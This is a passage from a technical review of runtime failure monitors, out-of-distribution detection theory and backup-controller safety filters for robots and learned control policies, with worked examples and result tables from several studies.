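$$(1-f)^{15} + 15f(1-f)^{14}.$$

The exact 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 32%, so the result is consistent with both the 0.5% used in simulation and a false alarm in almost one run in three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the robot would have to complete 598 normal runs without a false alarm, because $0.995^{598}$ is just under 0.05. The length of the runs also matters, because they lasted between one and ten minutes and the false alarm came in a ten-minute run that Munn and colleagues had deliberately made challenging.

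The same calculation gives a range of 78% to 95% for the detection rate. This range accounts for chance variation in individual runs, but not for the choice of faults. A different set of faults could give a rate well outside this range.

The most interesting evidence about novelty comes from errors outside these counts. While Munn and colleagues were setting up the robot, the monitor flagged configuration errors that nobody had planted, such as poorly tuned motor control in the wrists. But nobody knows how many others the monitor missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

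Munn and colleagues also gave a language model the monitor's data and a camera image and asked it to identify the cause of a failure from 21 categories. It chose correctly in 12 of 16 cases. It can't correctly label a cause outside those categories, so this step is least useful for new kinds of failure.

### Monitors that learn only from successes

Many robot arms learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of practising in a simulator, and they too can meet situations that their training didn't cover. Collecting examples of every possible failure is impractical, so several recent monitors learn only from successful runs.

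Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions at a time, and successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep conflicting, the robot is probably failing. Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues published in 2024, adds up these conflicts over the run. It also uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to check whether the task is progressing.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* It reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a single score and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold. They compared many scores on a range of manipulation tasks. Learned scores worked most consistently, especially one based on the estimated density of the observations, and FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier methods.

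FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the encoded observations have a high random network distillation score and the actions that the policy samples for the same situation are widely scattered. The paper compares FIPER with the central scores of both earlier monitors on five tasks, each with normal runs and runs under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows when FIPER's alarm came in the failures it caught, as a share of the maximum run length.

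| Task | Sentinel's score | FAIL-Detect's score | FIPER | FIPER's alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 27% |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 30% |

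On average, the alarm came after 42% of the maximum time with Sentinel's score and 35% with FAIL-Detect's. These times are measured from the start of the run, not from the mistake that made it fail, so they don't show how much time anyone had to intervene.

Sentinel adds up scores over a run, which has a drawback like the one in Danesh and Fern's test. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals are higher whatever the score measures. The FIPER study found that running totals detected failures mainly by run length, and therefore late. FIPER adds up only the scores from the most recent steps.

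FIPER caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, for an average accuracy of 0.78. Its thresholds were meant to allow false alarms in only 1% to 10% of successful runs. This version sets a separate threshold for each moment, so the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the run. Many test runs also took place under conditions missing from the calibration data. A threshold calibrated for whole runs reduced false alarms to 16%, but the monitor then caught only 72% of failures, and its average alarm came after 47% of the maximum time.

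The study also chose each method's number of recent steps and threshold type based on that method's results on these same five tasks. This gave every method the same advantage, so the ranking may be fair, but all the accuracies are probably higher than they would be on a new task.

Researchers have since applied monitors to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a normalising flow on successful demonstrations to learn how the robot and the objects normally move together. They tested it on ten simulated tasks with three planted faults: a gripper that stays open, an object that slips out of the gripper, and a movement towards the wrong compartment. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the open-gripper fault. FAIL-Detect averaged 0.72 over all three faults.

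Zhou and colleagues also tried general-purpose vision-language models as monitors. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 0.91 on the open gripper and 0.89 on the slipping object, but 0.49 on the wrong compartment, which is no better than guessing. These models took several seconds to respond, while the flow took less than a tenth of a second.

In both the FIPER and RC-NF studies, the researchers who proposed the new monitor also chose the test and ran the older monitors, which may explain some of the new monitor's lead.

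### When novelty and failure come apart

All these monitors treat unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. Checking how closely the two are related requires the outcomes of familiar and unfamiliar runs, including familiar runs that fail. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports counts of these outcomes for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. Mahato and Ren ran it on five simulated tasks, 100 times with normal images and 100 times with a black rectangle covering part of the image.

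| Images | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57 | 43 |
| Partly covered | 17 | 83 |

The rectangle nearly doubled the failure rate, so novelty helped predict failure. But 17 of the unfamiliar runs succeeded, and 43 of the familiar ones failed. A perfect novelty detector, which raises an alarm in every run with a covered image and in no other, would catch 83 of the 126 failures (66%) and raise a false alarm in 17 of the 74 successes (23%). Its accuracy would be 0.71 by the measure in the FIPER study. A better novelty score couldn't improve on this, because the detector already classifies every run correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

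The result depends heavily on which changes the test includes. Mahato and Ren also altered the colours of the images in 100 runs, and none of those runs failed. If the perfect novelty detector raised an alarm in these runs too, its false-alarm rate would rise to 67% and its accuracy would fall to 0.49, no better than chance. The absence of failures needs caution, however, because it is hard to see why different colours would prevent the failures that occurred in 43% of normal runs.

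Predicting failure directly avoids this limit but requires examples of failure. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. The classifier's AUROC was 0.972 in failed runs with covered images, the kind it had trained on, but 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead. The 0.972 is optimistic because the test runs began from the same starting positions as the training runs.

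The classifier also averaged 3.3 warnings per run with normal images, although Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that only 5% of steps in those runs exceeded it. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many normal runs fail.

FIPER's two-part rule is another attempt to separate novelty from failure. The study sorted its runs into four groups, by whether conditions were familiar and whether the robot succeeded. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher in familiar runs that failed than in unfamiliar runs that succeeded, as a failure detector requires. Neither score was enough alone. An alarm triggered by either score caught every failure but also went off in 95% of successful runs, compared with 35% when FIPER required both scores and used the same type of threshold.

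Because the monitor requires both signs, it raises no alarm when only one appears. For example, a policy that samples nearly the same wrong action every time would not trigger an alarm, however unfamiliar the object it meets.

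## Whether unanticipated novelty can be detected in principle

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible change, including those nobody has thought of. The proofs about novelty detection are mostly discouraging, because they show that no monitor works in every new situation unless engineers assume something about what new situations are like. They also show which assumptions are sufficient and what drawbacks each one has.

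### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the cart reaches an aisle with an ordinary concrete floor. In one world the floor is sound. In the other, a leaking pipe has washed away the ground underneath, and the concrete will collapse under the cart. An ideal monitor would stop the cart only at the hollow floor. No monitor can do this if four premises hold:

- Both worlds are possible, as far as the engineers know.
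- The monitor's decision depends only on the cart's observations and actions so far, and perhaps on chance.
- Those observations and actions are identical in both worlds until the cart drives in.
- Driving in is harmless in one world and destroys the cart in the other.

Let $q$ be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm before the cart drives in. The monitor receives the same inputs whether the floor is hollow or sound, so $q$ is both the detection rate for hollow floors and the false-alarm rate for sound ones. A monitor that catches 95% of hollow floors will therefore also stop the cart at 95% of the sound floors that look like them.

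A small difference between the worlds helps only a little. If $P_{hollow}$ and $P_{sound}$ are the probabilities of everything the cart might observe beforehand, then for any monitor

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le D_{TV}(P_{hollow}, P_{sound}).$$

If 3% of hollow floors have a visible crack and hollow floors otherwise look the same as solid ones, the total variation distance between the monitor's observations of the two kinds of floor is 0.03. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can then catch at most 4% of hollow floors, however large its network is.

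The monitor could still stop the cart at every such aisle. If a collapse is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, this is worthwhile when more than about 1 aisle in 10,000 is hollow. For genuine novelty, nobody knows that frequency. There also isn't always a safe way to refuse. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell which is which, but must pick one.

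Each remedy works by making one of the premises false.

| Remedy | Premise that no longer holds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Richer sensors, such as ground radar | The observations are identical | Somebody has to know what to measure |
| Assumed similarity | Both worlds are possible | Situations that look alike must have similar consequences |
| Outside advice | The monitor has only the cart's own observations | The adviser must know more than the cart, and the cart must know when to ask |

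A cautious test, such as resting one wheel on the concrete, also makes the observations differ, but the test itself must be safe. Most monitors rely on assumed similarity and let the agent continue when its situation resembles earlier ones that went well. Conformal calibration doesn't change this, since it limits only false alarms in normal runs.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on normal examples can learn to detect novel ones. They found that this depends on which kinds of new data are possible, and that for some broad sets of possibilities no algorithm can learn to do it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to detection performance measured by AUROC.

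In their framework, a *domain* is a pair of distributions, one for normal observations and one for new ones. The algorithm receives $n$ normal examples and picks a rule $h$ from a set $H$. The rule labels every observation as familiar or new. If a share $\alpha$ of later observations is new, the rule's risk is

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{in}(h) + \alpha\,R^{out}(h),$$

where $R^{in}$ is its false-alarm rate and $R^{out}$ its miss rate. Detection is *learnable* for a set of domains if one algorithm comes ever closer to the best rule in $H$, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set and every $\alpha$:

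$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^\alpha(h_n)\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R^\alpha(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0.$$

Here $h_n$ is the rule the algorithm picks after $n$ examples.

If the set contains all domains, detection isn't learnable unless the rules in $H$ all give the same answers, because normal and novel data can overlap. For example, some speed readings may occur both in normal driving and after a fault. The best rule accepts those readings if faults are very rare and rejects them if faults are very common. The normal examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the best rule in both.

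Removing the overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues consider all domains in which no observation can be both normal and new, and prove that detection is still unlearnable under three conditions:

- $H$ has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of observations that its rules can label in every possible combination.
- For every observation, at least one rule in $H$ labels it as new.
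- There is no limit to how many different observations a rule in $H$ can accept as familiar.

These conditions are easy to meet. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is what makes ordinary classification learnable. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and novel observations don't overlap, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible observations is finite. Digital photographs technically meet this criterion, but a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers of 256 levels each has $256^{3072}$ possible versions. A similar impossibility theorem holds for the AUROC, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

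Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by allowing any rule and letting the algorithm collect any number of normal examples, provided it eventually stopped. Detection without overlap was still unlearnable.

An artificial example shows why. Suppose the cart's normal speeds are a million particular values scattered between 0 and 2 m/s, and a fault produces a million other values scattered among them. After 1,000 normal readings, almost every new reading will be a value the monitor has never seen, whether or not there is a fault. The monitor can either flag unseen values and raise false alarms almost constantly, or accept them and miss almost every fault. This is the same as the two-worlds argument, with unseen values in place of the floor.

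Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain without overlap. If 10% of observations are new, that limit is 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 risk of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Unlike those scattered values, real speeds that are close together are usually alike, so if 1.50 m/s is normal, 1.5001 m/s almost certainly is too. Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which assumptions of this kind restore learnability when there is no overlap.

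| Further assumption | Learnable? | Can engineers know the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates normal from new observations | Yes | If normal observations lie in a region of known size |
| The density of normal or of new observations changes only gradually | Yes | If normal observations lie in a region of known size |
| Normal observations fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
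| The region is convex and normal observations have a density | Yes | No |

Under the gap assumption, a detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a normal example. It never accepts a novel observation, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the normal region. Assuming only that the normal region is convex is not enough, because most of the data may lie on the region's edge. If 99% of normal observations lie on a circle and 1% inside it, the smallest convex polygon containing any finite sample contains at most 1% of later normal observations.

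However, engineers have to know the right value of $\tau$ beforehand, and for genuine novelty nobody knows it. Suppose the cart's monitor records each push with the speed that follows, and ignore sensor noise. With $\tau = 0.5$ m/s, it will detect the wet floor, where the speed is 1.0 m/s too high, but miss the damp floor, where the speed is 0.1 m/s too high.

These theorems cover the worst case, so a monitor may still work well on the changes that actually occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and standard tests have helpful properties. That is plausible, but a new kind of change may lack those properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and they leave open the question of when a detector can identify new data that closely resemble the normal data.

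### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Another approach is to require correct answers but allow the learner to abstain. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which an opponent picks an input at each step, and the learner must predict the output to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ or answer "I don't know". If it abstains, it observes the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is outside the tolerance. The probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit.

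One example is a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight, without knowing who these two regulars are. With 20 regulars, there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evidence so far. If all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it abstains, sees what happens and eliminates at least one pair, so it abstains at most 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each guest list might have to abstain about a million times.

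The method resembles ensemble disagreement, but its ensemble contains every hypothesis that the evidence allows. If one of these hypotheses is true, any answer they all agree on must be correct, whereas five trained networks can agree on a wrong answer by accident.

Abstentions can still be very numerous. Suppose an aisle is safe only if certain switches are on, and the learner doesn't know which of 40 switches matter. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. One that may never be wrong could need on the order of $2^{20}$ abstentions, about a million, because most of the answers it gets are "unsafe" and rule out very little. Noise also adds to the cost. To estimate one unknown probability to within $\varepsilon$, the learner abstains

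$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times, which is about 1,060 for a tolerance of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure. A model of an environment may contain thousands of such probabilities.

For genuine novelty, the more serious limitation is that the true rule must be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose fights also break out whenever the bar shows a football match. Once the learner has narrowed the possibilities to one pair, it never abstains again, so it will predict a quiet evening during the next match. Li, Littman and Walsh left this case as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the requirement a major limitation and studies models that can't represent the environment exactly.

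### Rejecting examples after seeing the test data

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the test data differ from the training data in any way, even if an opponent picks them. In return, the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test examples before it decides which ones to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
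2. Search for another classifier of the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test examples.
3. Reject every example on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining test examples until no such classifier exists.

The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class. This rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test examples and Rejectron had not rejected them, the true rule would meet the search criteria, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new examples from the same distribution.

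With $n$ training examples, $n$ test examples and a class of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the classifier errs on at most a share $2\varepsilon^*$ of the test distribution and rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of the training distribution, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d = 10$, a million examples of each kind, and 99% confidence, the limits are about 7% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. There is also a proof that no algorithm can improve much on this rate in general.

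The guarantee limits the share of rejections only for data from the training distribution. For test data, that share can be higher by up to the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If someone repaints every wall, that distance may be 1, and the classifier may reject every image. This is unavoidable because the classifier sometimes should reject nearly everything.

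The learner also needs a batch of test examples, but a cart at the entrance to an aisle has to decide at once. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that finding a suspicious cluster afterwards can still be valuable, as with unusual lung scans early in an epidemic. The labelling rule must stay the same as well. A wet floor that looks dry breaks this condition because the same input now leads to a different outcome.

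### Asking a mentor for help

An agent that can't tell a harmless action from a fatal one might ask somebody who can. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often it would have to ask. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a *mentor*, who shows the action $\pi^m(x_t)$ that they would take. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these chances, and the agent's *regret* is how far its own chance falls short of the mentor's:

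$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes $\mu_t$. To transfer advice from one input to another, it relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

In other words, the mentor's action for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

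Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs from 0 to 1 into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn anything about one section from advice about another. With $L = 1$, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

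However, if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both tend to zero as $T$ grows. A finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, is sufficient. A finite VC dimension is also sufficient if no opponent can concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

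The algorithm for this case follows a policy drawn from a weighted list of candidates, which it updates by asking the mentor at random moments. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor advised the action the algorithm is about to take.

The proof multiplies two bounds. Because the class is learnable, the agent departs from the mentor's choice on roughly $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of values that describe an input. Because the agent asks the mentor when an input is unfamiliar, each departure adds a risk of at most about $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. The total risk is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. The number of questions stays limited because only so many inputs in a bounded region can be far apart.

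The convergence is very slow. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent would need about 100,000 questions over a million steps when $n = 1$. With eight numbers, as for the moon lander, it would need about 670,000, and the limit on regret would still be around 0.44. These are upper limits, so an agent might do better in practice, but they guarantee little for a robot with a camera, whose input contains far more than eight numbers.

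### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are evaluated on the same sequence of inputs, and only survival is rewarded. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues let each action affect the next state, with no resets and no guarantee that the agent can return to an earlier state. The agent must also earn reward, and they compare its total with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters "Hell" while the mentor enters "Heaven" therefore has a regret of $T-1$.

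The algorithm starts as a standard learner that is given the correct action at every step. It is then modified so that it is given the correct action only when it asks, at random moments. Adding questions in unfamiliar states produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also provably earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

That last proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Local generalization of the transitions limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. The total regret is then at most $T+1$ times the regret in the catastrophe model, which shrinks fast enough for the average loss per step to tend to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues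 acknowledge that both improvements are barely noticeable when $n$ is large, and suggest that recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

### Whether the agent knows when to ask

Both results assume that the agent can correctly measure the distance between a new input and earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or build the description in which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to measure distance to having a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem. The theorems therefore assume reliable novelty detection and show what an agent could achieve with it.

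They use X-rays to illustrate the difficulty. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart. Someone who knows about the jump can build that into the description. But if a network learned its features from data without such a jump, nothing in that data taught it to separate the two, just as nothing in the training data taught Li and Lu's classifier to separate dogs from cats.

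A mentor doesn't solve the wet-floor problem either. In both papers, the mentor's action depends only on the input the agent receives, which doesn't show the water. A real supervisor might see the water and give better advice, but the cart would have no reason to ask.

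## Stopping and switching to a backup controller

An alarm prevents harm only if it sounds while the machine can still do something safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so detecting the danger at that point would not help, however accurate the monitor.

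### How late an alarm can come

A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller can avoid failure from there. To define this exactly, let $F$ be the set of failures, such as collisions. Let $T$ be a set of states without failures that the system never leaves while the backup is in control, such as standing still in a safe place. Start in state $x_0$ and let the backup choose every action, so that the system passes through $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_H$. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define the recoverable set as

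$$\mathcal{R} = \{x_0 : x_0, \dots, x_H \notin F \text{ and } x_H \in T\}.$$

The backup has to take over while the state is still in the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$. This set depends on the backup. For a car, a backup that can steer around obstacles has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 m/s, its brakes engage 0.6 seconds after a hazard becomes observable, and it then slows by 6 m/s every second. Before it stops, it covers

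$$15 \times 0.6 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 9 + 18.75 = 27.75 \text{ m}.$$

If the hazard is 30 m ahead, the alarm can come at most 0.15 seconds later than this. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the vehicle needs 46.5 m to stop. It would then hit the hazard at about 10 m/s, although a calculation for dry roads puts the vehicle inside the recoverable set.

Stopping is also much safer for some machines than for others. A robot arm bolted to a table can usually lock its joints and stay there safely for hours, unless it has trapped someone's hand. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so it has to put its foot down and regain its balance before it stops. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and reaching the hard shoulder means driving on with the sensors that may have caused the alarm.

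An aeroplane can't stop in flight. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect an imminent crash, whatever the cause.

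### A simple controller behind a complex one

The *Simplex architecture* applies this idea to controllers that are too complex to verify. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- An *advanced controller*, such as a neural network, proposes each action.
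- A *baseline controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe from any recoverable state.
- A *decision module* checks each proposed action and gives control to the baseline controller if the action would make the state unrecoverable.

Suppose the warehouse cart can brake from 2.0 m/s in 1.0 m and has 1.5 m of room. The decision module accepts a push that should bring the cart to 2.0 m/s but rejects one that should bring it to 3.0 m/s, because the cart would then need 2.25 m to stop. The module checks only at intervals, so it needs a safety margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the maximum amount the state can change between two checks. At 2.0 m/s and ten checks a second, the margin is 0.2 m.

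This design suits learned policies, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers it for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The decision module doesn't have to detect whether the policy has met something new. It can stop the policy from driving into a shelf whether the error comes from a repainted wall, a software bug or the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the advanced controller.

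However, the proof depends on a model of the machine, so it can fail when the physics changes. On the wet floor, the decision module would accept the push to 2.0 m/s, but the cart would reach 3.0 m/s and need up to 4.5 m to stop. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable set. If their estimate is too large, the backup takes over too late, and if it is too small, the backup interrupts safe work.

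### Blending the two controllers

Sudden switches can also make a machine jerk. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore uses a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs and changes the weights during operation. In 2021, Rana and colleagues used an ensemble of simulation-trained policies to set such weights on the wheeled robot and robot arm whose policies had often failed on their own.

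Their method describes each controller's proposal as a bell curve over actions. The policies' curve has mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, which grows when the policies disagree. For the hand-built controller, the method adds simulated sensor noise to the inputs and measures how much the output varies, which gives $\mu_\psi$ and $\sigma_\psi^2$. Multiplying the two curves gives a new one with mean

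$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_\psi^2\,\mu_\pi + \sigma_\pi^2\,\mu_\psi}{\sigma_\psi^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}.$$

Suppose the cart's policies propose 2.0 m/s and its hand-built controller proposes 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the policies' standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, the combined speed is 1.8 m/s. If it is 0.6 m/s, the combined speed is 1.1 m/s, close to the hand-built controller's choice.

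On the two office routes, where the policy alone had collided, the blended controller reached the goal in 135 and 117 seconds, about half the hand-built controller's 274 and 277. With the blended controller, the arm reached as many goals as with the hand-built one and finished in positions from which it could move more freely, with an average score of 0.089 instead of 0.066. For unfamiliar goals, the blend stayed close to the hand-built controller to avoid failures, which left the arm somewhat less free to move.

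Blending loses the guarantee that Simplex gets from giving the baseline controller full control. An average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the blend may drive straight into it. The weights also depend on the policies disagreeing, and the policies wouldn't disagree on a wet floor that looks dry.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

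Simplex requires a mathematical description of the recoverable set, which is hard to write for a tower of wooden blocks seen through a camera. A *latent safety filter* instead learns the set inside a world model, but the model may be wrong about the dangerous states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example with a simulated car that never entered one forbidden zone during training. When the world model simulated a drive into the zone, its next predictions put the car back in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would learn to treat the zone as safe.

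UNISafe, the filter introduced in that paper, treats strong disagreement between models as a second kind of failure. Engineers build and use it as follows:

1. They train a world model on recorded runs with the failures labelled, along with a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when latent state $z$ is a known kind of failure.
2. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state. The Jensen-Rényi divergence between its predictions is the disagreement $u$.
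3. They use conformal calibration on held-out runs to choose a threshold $\epsilon$ for the disagreement.
4. They combine both kinds of failure in one number, which is negative if either occurs:
$$m = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$
where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.
5. Inside the world model, reinforcement learning finds a safety value $V$ and a fallback policy that keeps it as high as possible. Leaving out a discount factor,
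$$V = \min\{m,\; \max_a V'\},$$
where $V'$ is the value after action $a$.
6. During operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If its safety value is too low, the fallback policy acts instead.

With $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a state with $\ell = 0.8$ and a disagreement of 0.9 gets $m = -0.4$, although the classifier alone would label it safe. If every available action leads to states with a value of −0.4 or less, the current state's value is also at most −0.4. Low values therefore spread backwards through the imagined runs, so the fallback policy can act before the robot reaches the unfamiliar state, while there is still a way to avoid it.

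UNISafe was tested in simulation on a robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Incomplete | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
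| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating noise from disagreement | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the actions and left more runs unfinished. The version that treated noise as a lack of knowledge had slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished runs. In a harder test with varied block sizes, weights and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the filter for known failures, and 22% with UNISafe.

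The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones at the calibrated threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 changed these figures to 85% and 96%. Raising it by 0.3 changed them to 98% and 43%, so the filter missed more than half of the unsafe states. The designers could measure this because they had calculated the true safe set from the car's equations.

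The designers also used their knowledge of the task to decide which unfamiliar states were harmless. In one version, the arena had an obstacle in the middle, and the car could safely avoid it by driving out. They switched off the disagreement penalty outside the arena so that the filter wouldn't treat a successful escape as a failure.

UNISafe's designers tested it on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, where the arm had to remove a block from a tower without toppling it and then place the block on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, 90 of which had ended in failure. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. With UNISafe, the tower collapsed in 8% of the replays, compared with 82% when the filter covered only known failures. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses, but the replays included no successful runs, so they don't show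 how often it would interrupt good play.

UNISafe assumes that a run starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. These assumptions exclude many changes a deployed robot might meet. In Cao and Bansal's tests, the filter missed a slippery patch and often stalled in a more complex task.

### The price of caution

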